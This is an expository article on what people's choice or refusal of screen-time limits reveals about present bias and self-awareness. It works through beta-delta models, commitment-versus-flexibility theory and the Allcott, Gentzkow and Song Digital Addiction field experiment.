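# What the demand for screen-time limits shows about present bias and self-awareness

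## What a screen-time limit is and why a self-aware user might want one

A screen-time limit is a setting that caps how long a person can use an app, a website or a whole device, usually per day. Parents set such limits for their children, and many adults set them for themselves. The adults' choice is puzzling because someone who thinks they have watched enough short videos can close the app at any moment.

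People who set a limit often undo it. In *Android's Pause Point cured my doomscrolling*, the technology writer Cipriani (2026) describes setting a two-hour daily limit on his social media apps. Each time he reached it, he tapped the bypass button, typed in the passcode and went back to scrolling. Eventually this became automatic, and he switched the limits off. He chose both to set the limit and to break it, and the economics of self-control is largely about how to interpret this kind of behavior.

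### Timers, blockers and locks

On an Android phone, the user can set a timer for an app. When the time runs out, the app closes and its icon dims until midnight. According to Google's *Manage how you spend time on your Android phone with Digital Wellbeing*, the user has to delete the timer in the settings to get back in sooner, and can protect timers with a four-digit PIN to make this harder. A separate Focus mode pauses chosen apps altogether, but it has a button for taking a break.

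Apple's App Limits worked in much the same way up to iOS 26, the 2025 version of the iPhone's software. They reset at midnight, and Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad* says users can delete them at any time. A switch called "Block at End of Limit", which appeared only once the user had set a passcode, determined what happened when the limit was reached. With the switch off, the user could tap "Ignore Limit" and carry on, as iDownloadBlog's *Fix Screen Time App Limits not working at all in iOS 26* explains. In September 2026, iOS 27 replaced App Limits with Time Allowances, a daily total that the user divides among categories such as games and social media. Apple (2026) presented the allowances as a tool for parents, but adults can set them on their own devices, as Timing's *Screen Time on iPhone* notes.

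Some apps, such as TikTok and Instagram, also have a daily limit in their own settings that covers only that app. People who find the built-in tools too easy to get around can turn to third-party blockers. WhistleOut's *how to set screen limits on iPhone* recommends physical products such as Brick, which keep an app locked until the owner taps the phone against a particular object. Mehta (2026), in *Google made Android 17's best feature a Pixel 11-exclusive*, took up the app Stroll as a substitute for Google's newest tool. Stroll makes its user walk to earn time on social media. AppBlock's support page *How to block Settings or Screen Time on iPhone* explains how to lock the phone's settings menu, because many customers want to stop themselves from disabling the blocker.

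The Google tool that Mehta wanted is Pause Point, which the company announced in May 2026. It makes the user wait ten seconds before a distracting app opens but doesn't cap screen time, and the user must restart the phone to switch it off. Google's *Reclaim your time with Pause Point* describes it as a middle ground between timers, which are "easy to snooze", and lockouts, which are not always practical.

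A hard limit is one that the user cannot lift on reaching it, while a soft limit can be dismissed or extended. Most of the limits that come with a phone are soft. A passcode makes a limit hard if a friend keeps the code, but makes little difference if the user also knows it, as Cipriani did. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, instead classify commitments by the size of the penalty. The softest carry only a small psychological penalty for giving in, harder ones carry real penalties such as lost money, and the hardest carry penalties so large that they remove the option. They add that soft commitments seem to be more common, and that economic theory does little to explain them.

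Their review also defines a commitment device, the wider class to which self-imposed limits belong, as an arrangement by which people restrict their own later options, or make some of them harder or more expensive to choose, mainly to carry out a plan they might otherwise abandon. The definition includes the motive, so it excludes a parent's limit on a child's tablet. It also excludes a zero-minute Android timer with a PIN if the owner set it to keep somebody else out of an app, a use Google suggests. The phone may store the same setting in all of these cases, so a count of active limits alone would not distinguish commitment devices from other limits.

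### Present bias

In the standard economic model of choice over time, people have no use for a screen-time limit. They are impatient at a constant rate: each further day of delay multiplies the value of a pleasure or a cost by the same factor, δ, which is at most 1. However impatient they are, they make the same trade-off between Tuesday and Wednesday on Monday as they do on Tuesday, so they keep to their plans unless something unexpected happens.

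Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if people weigh future dates by how far off they are, only a constant discount rate ensures that someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will always confirm it. Under any other pattern of discounting, today's best plan is generally one that the same person will later drop, even if everything turns out as expected. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. People who foresee that they will drop their plans can likewise close off options, or arrange a penalty in advance, which Strotz called precommitment. Or they can choose the best of the plans they will really follow. He observed that people often pay to precommit, and that he did so himself by taking his academic salary in twelve instalments when he could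 have had it in nine and earned the interest.

Present bias is one departure from the constant rate. A present-biased person gives extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, so their choice in the moment differs from the one they would have made in advance. The term comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper *Doing It Now or Later*, which gives an example. If people were asked in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. If they were asked again on the morning of 1 April, most would be inclined to put the work off.

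The usual formula adds one number to the standard model. Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict between a saver's present and future selves:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the person's wellbeing in period t and Uₜ is what they try to maximise when period t arrives. The new number, β, lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight they put on everything later than now. At β = 1 the formula becomes the standard model again. Laibson plotted it with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives a weight of 1 to the current period, 0.594 to the next, and about 0.588 and 0.582 to the two after that. When this person compares the next period with the one after it, they discount the later one by 1 per cent. Once the next period has become the present, they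 discount the later one by about 41 per cent, so they may reverse their plan.

Scrolling fits the formula well, since the pleasure is immediate and the harm comes later. Suppose an evening of scrolling gives a user pleasure worth 10 and does 15 worth of harm the next day, in tiredness and lost time. Let β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. The day before, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so β shrinks them equally. The evening's value is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −3, and the user would rather not scroll. When the evening comes, the pleasure counts in full but the harm is still discounted, so the value is 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 and the user scrolls.

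Ordinary impatience does not explain the same evening well. A time-consistent person would take the 10 tonight only if their δ were below two thirds per day, and at that rate anything a week away would count for less than 6 per cent of its value. They would also have wanted to scroll when asked the day before. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, generalise the argument by imagining a man who cares just 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted every day at that rate, he would give a day one year away only 2.6 per cent of the weight he gives today, and nobody discounts the future that heavily. They conclude that any noticeable discounting over a few days is evidence of present bias.

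### What the user expects to do

Present-biased users have a reason to set a limit only if they expect to overuse their phone later. To represent this foresight, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, add a second number, which the literature on limits often writes as β̃ ("beta tilde"). It is the β that a person believes their future self will have. A sophisticated person knows their own bias exactly (β̃ = β). A naive person expects to have none (β̃ = 1). A partially naive person knows they are biased but underestimates how much, so β̃ lies between β and 1.

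Suppose a user's true β is 0.6, but they believe it will be 0.8. They expect to weigh 10 against 0.8 × 15 = 12 and put the phone down. When the evening comes, they weigh 10 against 0.6 × 15 = 9 and keep using it. The table compares this user with three others who face the same evening. Its last column shows the most each would give up, the day before, for a hard limit.

| User | β | β̃ | Desired use | Predicted use | Actual use | Value of a hard limit |
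| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-consistent | 1 | 1 | None | None | None | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0.6 | 0.6 | None | Scrolls | Scrolls | 3 |
| Partially naive | 0.6 | 0.8 | None | None | Scrolls | 0 |
| Naive | 0.6 | 1 | None | None | Scrolls | 0 |

The sophisticated user expects an outcome worth −3 without the limit and 0 with it, so the limit is worth 3 to them. The partially naive user is just as biased but expects 0 either way, so they see no value in the limit.

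Distinguishing desired, predicted and actual use helps because studies of limits measure different ones. The gap between desired and actual use is the size of the self-control problem. The gap between desired and predicted use is the part of the problem the user is aware of, and in this model only this gap makes a limit attractive. The gap between predicted and actual use is the user's error in predicting their own behavior.

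A user can want a limit without knowing exactly how present-biased they are. Anyone who believes their β is below two thirds (β̃ < 2/3) will correctly predict that they are going to scroll. A user who believes it is 0.65 is slightly too optimistic but still wants the limit.

Self-knowledge does not help much without a limit. In the evening, the sophisticated user scrolls just as the naive one does. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) show that awareness can even make things worse when the reward is immediate. Suppose a treat improves the longer a person waits for it. Someone who knows they will give in near the end has less reason to hold out just before then, and therefore less reason the day before that. This reasoning can continue back to the first day, so that they take the treat at once. A naive person, wrongly expecting to hold out, waits longer and may do better.

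A limit can help even if the user can override it. In the example, the user prefers scrolling to stopping by only 1 unit when the moment comes, so any limit that takes more than 1 unit of hassle to dismiss will hold. A single tap probably isn't enough hassle, and typing a passcode evidently wasn't enough for Cipriani.

### From a limit to self-awareness

A time-consistent person gains nothing by removing an option, and is worse off if circumstances change and they want it. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of a ten-mile training run. A runner with standard preferences would at best be indifferent to the contract, and would refuse to sign if she had even slight uncertainty about the run. A fully naive runner would not want it either, because she is sure that she will run the whole way.

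That leaves people who have a self-control problem and know it. O'Donoghue and Rabin wrote in 1999 that only these "sophisticated" people would want a smaller set of choices, and they counted alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that lock money away until December) as evidence that some sophistication exists. They noted that researchers looking for proof of time inconsistency treat such devices as "smoking guns". But they did not think people were fully sophisticated, since smokers who have repeatedly failed to quit still predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

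The same inference applied to phones is that a person who chooses to limit their own future use has a present bias and is at least partly aware of it. Much of the research on screen-time limits bears on whether this is right. O'Donoghue and Rabin were themselves warning by 2015 that economists drew the conclusion too quickly.

The answer also matters outside economics, to anyone who builds a recommender, the system that chooses and orders the posts or videos a user sees. A recommender trained on clicks and viewing time learns from choices people make in the moment. Suppose the user in the example spends an evening scrolling, and so does a second user, who loses only 5 the next day and is glad to have spent the evening that way. Their viewing data is the same, so the system will offer both of them more. But only the first user, if sophisticated, has a reason to set a limit the day before.

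## What theory says a chosen or refused limit can reveal

Choosing a limit suggests that a person is present-biased and knows it, and refusing one also supports an inference. According to *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), borrowers who turn down structured payments are either time-consistent, and would not benefit from the structure, or naive, and do not realise that they would.

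The example of the scrolling user seemed to support both conclusions only because every evening was the same and the user had no other reason to want a limit.

### Why a self-aware user may refuse

That user gets 10 units of pleasure from an evening's scrolling and suffers 15 units of harm the next day. Suppose that on some evenings scrolling gives 25 units of pleasure instead of 10, perhaps because an old friend is online. Such evenings occur with probability q, and the user learns which kind it is only when the evening comes. The harm is 15 either way. Judged from the day before, scrolling has a net value of −5 on an ordinary evening and +10 on a valuable one.

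The sophisticated user (β = β̃ = 0.6) knows that they will scroll on both kinds of evening. A hard limit saves them 5 on an ordinary evening and costs them 10 on a valuable one, so its expected benefit is

5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q

Accepting the limit is worthwhile only for someone who has good use for the phone on fewer than one evening in three. Someone who has good use for it two evenings in five should refuse the limit, even though they are just as biased and self-aware as someone who accepts it.

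A small amount of effort can also deter users whose q is well below 1/3. At q = 0.2 the expected benefit is 2, but it comes in the future, so the user multiplies it by β and values it at 1.2 today. The effort of setting up the limit comes today and counts in full. If that effort is greater than 1.2, the user won't set the limit.

An observer can't distinguish this refusal from a time-consistent user's. A time-consistent user refuses the limit because they would skip screen use on ordinary evenings anyway, so the limit would only block use on the valuable ones. The partially naive user who believes their β is 0.8 refuses for the same reason, but wrongly expects to skip the ordinary evenings.

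### Commitment against flexibility

If people could design any restriction they liked for their future selves, how strict should it be? Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked this out for a person who divides a fixed sum between consumption now, c, and consumption later, k. A taste shock, θ, determines how much current consumption is worth, and only the person observes it. When the moment comes, they maximise

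θU(c) + βW(k)

where U and W convert consumption in each period into wellbeing. Beforehand, they wanted to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k), without the β. If an outsider could verify θ, the person could sign a contract that allowed extra consumption only when θ was high. Since nobody else can see it, any freedom they keep for the good occasions is also available on the ordinary ones.

With two possible tastes, low (θL) and high (θH), a person whose β is above the ratio θL/θH should let their later self choose between a smaller and a larger amount. If β is close enough to 1, the later self will pick the amount the earlier self would have picked. If β is below the ratio, one fixed amount is best.

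Present bias inflates the low taste for phone use from θL to θL/β. Suppose phone use is worth 1.5 times as much on a valuable evening as on an ordinary one, so the ratio of low to high taste is 2/3. On an ordinary evening, a user with β = 0.6 feels as if the phone were worth 1.67 times its ordinary value, which is more than the 1.5 times it is worth on a valuable evening. They would misuse any freedom they had. A user with β = 0.8 feels as if it were worth only 1.25 times its ordinary value, so they are better off with a choice.

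When the taste θ can take many values, Amador and colleagues find that the best restriction always includes a cap, so that everyone whose taste is above some threshold ends up with the same amount. Without it, people with the strongest tastes would consume more than their earlier selves wanted for any taste, so letting them choose freely among high amounts has no value. For some distributions of tastes, the best restriction is only a cap, with complete freedom below it, as with a daily time limit on an app.

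The best limit is therefore stricter when the bias is strong relative to how much evenings vary. A very tight limit may come from a user who expects to be strongly biased, or from one with a mild bias whose evenings are all alike.

A soft limit, which the user can dismiss with a little hassle, can prevent ordinary evenings of scrolling and still allow valuable ones. No hard cap can do this in the scrolling example, because the evening is all or nothing. Suppose dismissing the limit takes 2 units of hassle. On an ordinary evening the user prefers scrolling by only 1 unit in the moment, so they stop. On a valuable evening they prefer it by 25 − 9 = 16 units, so they dismiss the limit. If a fifth of evenings are valuable (q = 0.2), the expected benefit is 5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 3.6, compared with 2 for the hard limit. The benefit stays positive until q reaches 5/7.

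A sophisticated user may thus choose the soft limit because it is the better tool, and their plan can include overriding it. In the savings model, Amador and colleagues call this kind of deliberate waste "money burning". They show that it is never needed when there are two possible tastes, because the person can adjust the amounts spent and saved instead, but it can help when there are three and the middle one is rare.

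### Laibson's missing commitments

In a short 2015 paper, *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson asked why people so rarely buy commitments outside experiments. His model is about a chore, such as signing up for a workplace pension. Each day the person learns how much effort the chore would take that day. The effort varies at random, with every value between a minimum and a maximum equally likely. The person can do the chore and be finished, or wait, lose an amount L, and face a new level of effort the next day.

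A present-biased person does the chore whenever its cost is below some cutoff, c*. At the cutoff, acting today is exactly as good as waiting:

c* = β(L + V)

Here V is the total cost the person expects from the next day onwards, including effort and any further losses. Because β shrinks the whole cost of waiting, the cutoff is too low and the person waits too often.

Before the first day, the person can commit to doing the chore on that day whatever it costs. The commitment itself is almost free. On average the effort will cost m, the mean of the range, so a sophisticated person commits only if V, their expected cost without a deadline, is higher than m. Solving the model shows that this happens when L lies in a certain band:

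(s − (1 − β)m) / (2 − β) < L < (s + (1 − β)m) / β

The variable s is half the difference between the lowest and highest cost. If L is below the band, delay does little harm and the person would rather wait for a good day. If L is above it, delay does so much harm that they will act at once without a deadline. When β = 1, both ends of the band equal s and nobody commits.

Laibson then used realistic numbers. He set β at 0.7, a typical estimate, and m at $20, for an hour's work at a typical wage. He set L at $5 a day, or $1,825 a year, which is roughly what a household earning about $61,000 loses by not collecting an employer's pension match. The cost of the chore ranges from nothing to $40. The band then runs from about $10.77 to $37.14. Since $5 is below that band, the sophisticated procrastinator turns the deadline down.

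In the model's solution at these values, a person with no deadline acts whenever the cost is below about $14.68, which happens on 37 per cent of days, and expects to lose $15.97 in all. A time-consistent person would use a cutoff of $20 and expect to lose $15, so the bias costs 97 cents. Because the deadline might fall on a day when the cost is high, it would cost $20 on average, about $4 more than the person expects to lose without it.

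Partial naivety weakens demand further. For someone who believes their β is 0.85, the band runs from about $14.78 to $27.06, a little less than half as wide. A price reduces demand much more. If the commitment costs $5 in fees and hassle, a sophisticated person wants it only when the cost of the chore hardly varies or when it varies enormously, with s at least 159.7. In the second case, an hour's chore with a mean cost of $20 would have to range from a cost of $180 to a pleasure worth $140. For the partially naive person, the first region disappears once the price reaches $3.53, and at $5 the second requires s to be at least 828.4. Laibson similarly wrote that commitment "survives only under special parameterizations".

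Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, proved a similar result for a broad class of cost distributions, using a person who decides each day whether to exercise, so his result does not depend on evenly spread costs or on the chore. In their simplest example, the effort of going to the gym is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the later benefit is 0.8, so that going is a mistake on the 20 per cent of days when the effort exceeds 0.8. A person with β̃ = 0.8 expects to go only when the effort is below 0.64, and so to stay at home wrongly on 16 per cent of days. A binding commitment would correct those days but also force them to go on the 20 per cent when they shouldn't. They refuse it, as does anyone who believes their β is higher.

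In a later lecture, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) listed the few pure commitments he could find in ordinary markets, including web-blocking software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. He also counted deleting apps to stop oneself from using them, and said that deleting a chess app from his iPad had saved him thousands of hours.

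Yet firms and universities discipline people all the time, with deadlines, attendance rules and laptop bans, and hardly ever advertise it. He calls this combination the commitment puzzle. He suggests that naive people see no need for discipline, so an employer gains nothing by promising it. But they choose employers by how well people have done there, which favors firms that coax effort out of their workers. As a result, people end up with commitments they never asked for.

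If this is right, someone who refuses a limit might still gain from having one. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* reports that structured payments seem to have helped borrowers who would not have chosen them. The borrowers' measured present bias did not account for these gains or predict who chose structured payments, even though naive present bias would be the obvious explanation for the gains. But the measure came from hypothetical survey questions, so it may have been too crude to detect a link.

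### A chore and a nightly habit

In Laibson's example, putting off a chore does little harm because the chore may be easier to do tomorrow. A phone user who scrolls away an ordinary evening gets no such benefit the next day.

A user sets up a limit once, but it works every night. At q = 0.2, the hard limit was worth 1.2 today for a single evening. Left on for 30 evenings, it is worth 36, ignoring ordinary discounting. The effort of setting it up could therefore outweigh the benefit for one evening but be small compared with the benefit over a month.

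The user may still not set up the limit, because doing so is a one-off chore that can wait. Waiting until tomorrow loses one evening's benefit, worth 1.2 today, but the effort of setting up then counts for only 0.6 of its full size. If the full effort is more than 3, a user who expects to do it tomorrow will put it off today, even though the limit is worth far more than that to them.

An Android timer is free, though, and takes less than a minute to set. Laibson concluded that people might voluntarily adopt free or nearly free commitments, so his theory does not predict that phone users will shun limits. How many it predicts will adopt them depends on the kind of choice they face. In the 2018 lecture, people choose how hard to work on a continuous scale. Anyone even slightly aware of their present bias expects to fall short, so even partially naive people accept free commitments. In the scrolling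 example, the choice is all or nothing, and a user with β̃ = 0.8 does not expect to lapse and so sees no need for a limit.

### When better self-knowledge lowers demand

Among people with the same bias, those who know themselves better aren't always keener on soft limits. In the moment, a user with β = 0.4 prefers scrolling by 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 4 units, so the limit that takes 2 units of hassle to dismiss won't stop them. If they know this, they refuse the limit, since they would go through the hassle every evening for nothing. If they believe their β is 0.6, they expect the limit to hold on ordinary evenings, so they set it and then dismiss it night after night. If they believe their β is 0.8, they refuse the limit because they expect to need no help.

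Demand for the limit thus appears and then disappears as β̃ rises from 0.4 to 0.8. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, makes the related argument that adoption can rise with naivety, because naive people underestimate how costly a commitment must be to work. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, the first version of their gym paper, prove that demand for penalty contracts can also rise and then fall as β̃ increases, when there is only a small chance that exercising will be a mistake.

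When there is more uncertainty, nobody in the model wants the contract. The people who think they are most biased see it as the most harmful because they expect to incur the penalty most often, so teaching someone about their own present bias could make them less willing to sign.

### Why people without present bias may choose limits

If people decided correctly and cared only about outcomes, choosing a costly restriction would still be good evidence that they were aware of their present bias. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) gives an extreme case. A severely biased person (β = 1/8) can complete a task in any of three periods and would tend to take a low payoff early. If she is sophisticated, she can prefer to pay a fixed tax on completing the task, the same in every period, because the tax makes her wait for a high payoff. Someone who believes herself time-consistent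 never wants the tax. The choice is weaker evidence when people may dislike temptation itself or misjudge what they are signing up for.

#### The cost of resisting

Gul and Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), described people by how they rank menus, meaning the sets of options they might face later. Take a user who can spend the evening reading, and who may or may not have a working social media app within reach. In the standard model they rank the menu {read, scroll} level with {read} if they would read either way. Gul and Pesendorfer allow a different ranking:

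{read} ≻ {read, scroll} ≻ {scroll}

The symbol ≻ means "is better than". The middle menu is better than the last one because this user will read even if the app is available. But reading with the app available takes willpower, so they would be happier without the app.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, each option has an ordinary value u and a temptation value v. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, and the menu of available options is worth that total minus the highest v on the menu. Let reading have u = 5 and v = 0, and scrolling u = 0 and v = 3. The menu with both options is worth 5 − 3 = 2, because the user reads but loses 3 units resisting the temptation to scroll. With scrolling removed, the menu is worth 5. The user would therefore give up as much as 3 units for a limit that blocks scrolling, even though they would read with or without it.

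If the temptation value of scrolling were 6 instead, the user would give in, and the menu with both options would be worth 0, the same as {scroll} alone. A sophisticated present-biased user also has this second ranking. Telling the two kinds of user apart requires knowing whether they value having the option to read even when the app is there, which a record that they set a limit does not show. Amador and colleagues extend their savings model to these preferences and note that a restriction then helps in two ways, by changing what people do and by sparing them the effort of resisting.

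In an experiment reported in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people committed themselves when they had little need to. Participants could earn a larger reward by waiting between 4 and 10 seconds. When they could bind themselves to the wait, they did so in 49 per cent of trials. In trials without that option, they gave up partway in only 1.7 per cent of cases, and three quarters of participants never gave up.

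This fits both a wish to avoid the strain of resisting and a habit of pressing whatever button is offered. A delay of a few seconds is also very different from an evening with a phone. The offer did help them somewhat, raising the predicted chance of getting the larger reward from 0.71 to 0.77.

#### Mistakes and pressure

Many people accept binding contracts in experiments, although the calculations above suggest that few should want them. Carrera and colleagues counted 31 studies, in which on average 35 per cent of participants chose self-imposed penalties and 46 per cent chose to restrict their options.

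Carrera and colleagues suggest that some take-up of commitment contracts is error. A contract that pays out only under certain conditions is hard to value, so people act on its true value plus a random mistake. Even if people undervalue the contract as often as they overvalue it, these mistakes raise take-up when few people want it. Suppose 5 people in 100 want the contract and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. On average, 4.5 of those 5 people accept it, and 9.5 of the other 95 accept it by mistake. Take-up is 14 per cent, and about two thirds of those who accept don't want the contract. People prone to such errors should also accept contracts to do the opposite, a prediction that Carrera and colleagues tested at a gym.

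People may also accept a limit because someone asked them to. They may like saying yes, feel pressure to, or assume that a researcher would only offer something worthwhile. These motives matter most in experiments. Someone who sets a phone timer on their own has sought out the limit, though a partner's complaints may have prompted them.

#### Optimism about the evening ahead

People can also break their plans because they misjudge their circumstances. A user might plan to spend half an hour on the phone but spend an hour because the day was more tiring than they expected. Even with a β of 1, they would overrun night after night as long as they kept expecting easier days.

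*Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate this optimism from present bias. Over two weeks, 209 students did small computer tasks that involved lining up sliders. On Monday morning they divided ten tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening, and on Monday evening they could divide them again. The morning choice normally had a one-in-five chance of being the one that counted, but students could raise this to four in five by agreeing to do extra tasks. At the start of the second week, half of the students saw a neutral record of whether they had moved tasks the week before and how far they had missed their predicted bedtimes.

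The two explanations predict different reactions to the record. Present-biased students who learn that they put things off should want more commitment but keep procrastinating as much as before, because their feelings in the moment haven't changed. Optimists should plan more realistically and procrastinate less.

Among students who had deferred work in week 1, those who saw the record deferred less in week 2 than their earlier behavior would have predicted, enough to cancel out the usual tendency to keep deferring. For each task they had deferred, they were also willing to do 0.44 more extra tasks to get commitment than students who had not seen the record. The researchers classed 25 per cent of the students who changed their plans as inconsistent because of discounting, 39 per cent because of beliefs and 21 per cent because of both. These shares are rough because only about three students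 in ten had moved any tasks in week 1 and half of those saw no record, so the classification probably rests on around thirty people.

The students' bedtimes are a closer parallel to screen time. On average, they went to bed 38 minutes later than planned, and seeing their record made them 13 percentage points less likely to miss their forecast. If evening phone use works the same way, part of the gap between planned and actual use comes from bad forecasts that better information could correct.

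But optimism explains refusals better than acceptances. As Breig and colleagues point out, someone whose only problem is optimism will not pay for commitment. In the scrolling example, a time-consistent user who thinks that valuable evenings never happen values a hard limit at exactly zero. They have no reason to refuse a free one, though, and a friend's suggestion might be enough to make them try it.

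If the user is also present-biased and knows it, optimism leads them to overcommit. A user who believes that one evening in ten is valuable, when the true figure is one in two, expects to gain 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 from each evening of the hard limit but loses 2.5.

### Take-up, refusal and strictness

Ericson and Laibson (2018) point out that a preference for the present and a preference for commitment need not go together. The table shows what different choices about limits would mean in the simple example with identical evenings, and what else could explain them.

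| The user's choice | Meaning if every evening is alike | Other possible reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts a free limit | Expects to overuse the phone and expects the limit to help | Resisting is tiring; error; pressure; optimism that makes the limit look harmless |
| Pays for a limit | The same, with a benefit large enough to cover the price | Resisting is tiring; error; pressure |
| Refuses a limit | Has no bias, or does not foresee its effects | Valuable evenings are common; set-up is a nuisance; expects to override it |
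| Chooses a soft limit over a hard one | Expects a little hassle to be enough | Wants to keep the valuable evenings |
| Chooses a very strict limit | Expects a strong pull in the moment | Evenings vary little; underestimates how often the phone will be useful |

A person's decision to accept a limit puts neither a lower nor an upper bound on their present bias. A user with no present bias (β = 1) may accept a limit by mistake or to save willpower. A user with β = 0.4 may set the same soft limit as one with β = 0.6 if both believe their β is 0.6.

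Likewise, the share of a population that accepts a limit can have several explanations. Suppose 14 per cent of users accept one. Perhaps only those 14 per cent are present-biased, and all of them are sophisticated and have predictable evenings. Perhaps everyone is present-biased, but the other 86 per cent are too naive to see the need for a limit or too unsure of their evenings to give up the flexibility. Or perhaps 5 per cent want the limit and one choice in ten is a mistake.

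## A field experiment on phone limits, forecasts and willingness to pay

Researchers can learn more from take-up if they also know how much the same people use their phones, how much they expected to and what they would pay for a limit. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured all of these in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults and concluded that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

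The 31 per cent figure is a model estimate. The limits reduced use by 16 per cent, and getting from that result to 31 per cent depends on assumptions about habit.

### Limits, a bonus and paid answers

Allcott and colleagues recruited participants in March and April 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants had to be US residents aged 18 to 64 with an Android phone. They installed Phone Dashboard, an app built for the study, which recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed in the study until 26 July. It focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, with browsers counted as one app. At the start, participants spent 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 minutes on these six apps.

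After three weeks of recording, the researchers let a random 60 per cent of participants set a daily limit for any app on their phone. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit while scrolling. When the time ran out, the app closed. Four in five users could then extend the limit, most of them only after a wait of randomly assigned length. The rest could not extend it. Anyone could opt out of the limits permanently, and about 4 per cent did.

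The researchers guided these users through the set-up, asking what limits each person would like on the six apps over the next three weeks and encouraging them to enter those limits. Entering them was optional and did not affect any payment.

In a separate lottery, a quarter of participants won a bonus for cutting their use of the six apps. It paid $50 for every hour by which they reduced their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 per hour of use avoided. They learned of the bonus three weeks before it started. Because the two lotteries were independent, some people had both the limits and the bonus, while others had neither and served as the control group.

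The researchers also paid for accurate forecasts. On three surveys, they told participants their recent average use and asked them to predict their future use. After the study, a participant earned $1 or $5 if one of their predictions, picked at random, was within 15 minutes of their actual use.

To measure willingness to pay, the researchers gave users a list of choices between keeping the limits for three more weeks and giving them up for money. The sum fell from $20 to −$1 down the list, and the row where a person switched from taking the money to keeping the limits showed how much they valued the limits. A similar list for the bonus started at $150. For 0.2 per cent of participants, chosen in advance, the researchers carried out the choice made in one row. Participants didn't know whether they were in this group when they answered, so they all had a reason to answer truthfully.

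### How people used the limits

Access to limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. The effect was 24 minutes in the first three weeks and still 19 minutes in the last week, six weeks after the final survey.

Allcott and colleagues report that about 89 per cent of the people with access had a binding limit at some point, and 78 per cent had one in the final three weeks. The figures differ because some people had dropped or loosened their limits by the end. The original article stresses the 78 per cent figure, while *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song on the same experiment, uses the 89 per cent figure.

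The researchers called a limit binding if it would have cut the person's use on even one day of the first three weeks, before the limits existed. This is a fairly easy test to pass, so some of the 78 per cent may have had limits that mattered only on unusual days. The average user set stricter limits, which would have removed 53 minutes a day from their earlier use of all apps, including 20 minutes from Facebook. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people extended their limits.

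People with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, so their total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes. They also reported spending about 4 more minutes a day on the six apps on other devices. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps, and Allcott and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

In the first survey, before participants had heard about the limits, only 23 per cent said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits on their apps, and 34 per cent were not interested at all. Some 42 per cent thought their overall phone use was about right, and 0.5 per cent thought it was too low. The rest thought it was too high and, on average, wanted it to be 34 per cent lower. According to the 2026 brief, about 40 per cent of the whole sample wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

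Take-up went well beyond this stated interest. Even if everyone who was unhappy with their phone use had kept a binding limit to the end, they would account for only 58 of the 78 percentage points of take-up. At least 20 points must come from people who said their use was about right. They may have had trouble with a single app, wanted a safeguard, or set a limit because a survey had just asked them to name one.

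### Willingness to pay

After three weeks with the limits, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them for another three weeks. About 58 per cent would have given up some money, and 20 per cent more than $10. Since 78 per cent kept binding limits to the end, many people used the limits but would not have paid for them. Laibson's calculations likewise suggested that more people would take up commitments if they were free.

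The bonus gives a second measure, because people who want help cutting back should value it for its incentive as well as its money. The behavior change premium is the amount people will pay for an incentive beyond what it is worth to them financially. Allcott and colleagues also account for the enjoyment that people lose by using their phones less.

In an appendix, Allcott and colleagues calculate the premium for the average participant, who expected to use the six apps for 2.5 hours a day without the bonus and 1.6 hours with it. The bonus is equivalent to a fixed payment of $7.03 a day minus $2.50 for each hour of use. At 1.6 hours, the deduction is $4, which leaves expected earnings of about $3. The participant also gives up 0.9 hours of use. Each of those hours would be worth between nothing and $2.50 at the time, so the lost enjoyment comes to about $1.10. Someone who expected no self-control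 problem would therefore value the bonus at $1.94 a day, but participants valued it at an average of $3.20 a day, or $64 in all, so the premium was $1.26 a day.

When the researchers asked participants for their reasons, 24 per cent chose the statement that they had wanted an incentive to use their phone less, even if it meant a smaller payment. This group had a substantially higher premium than the others.

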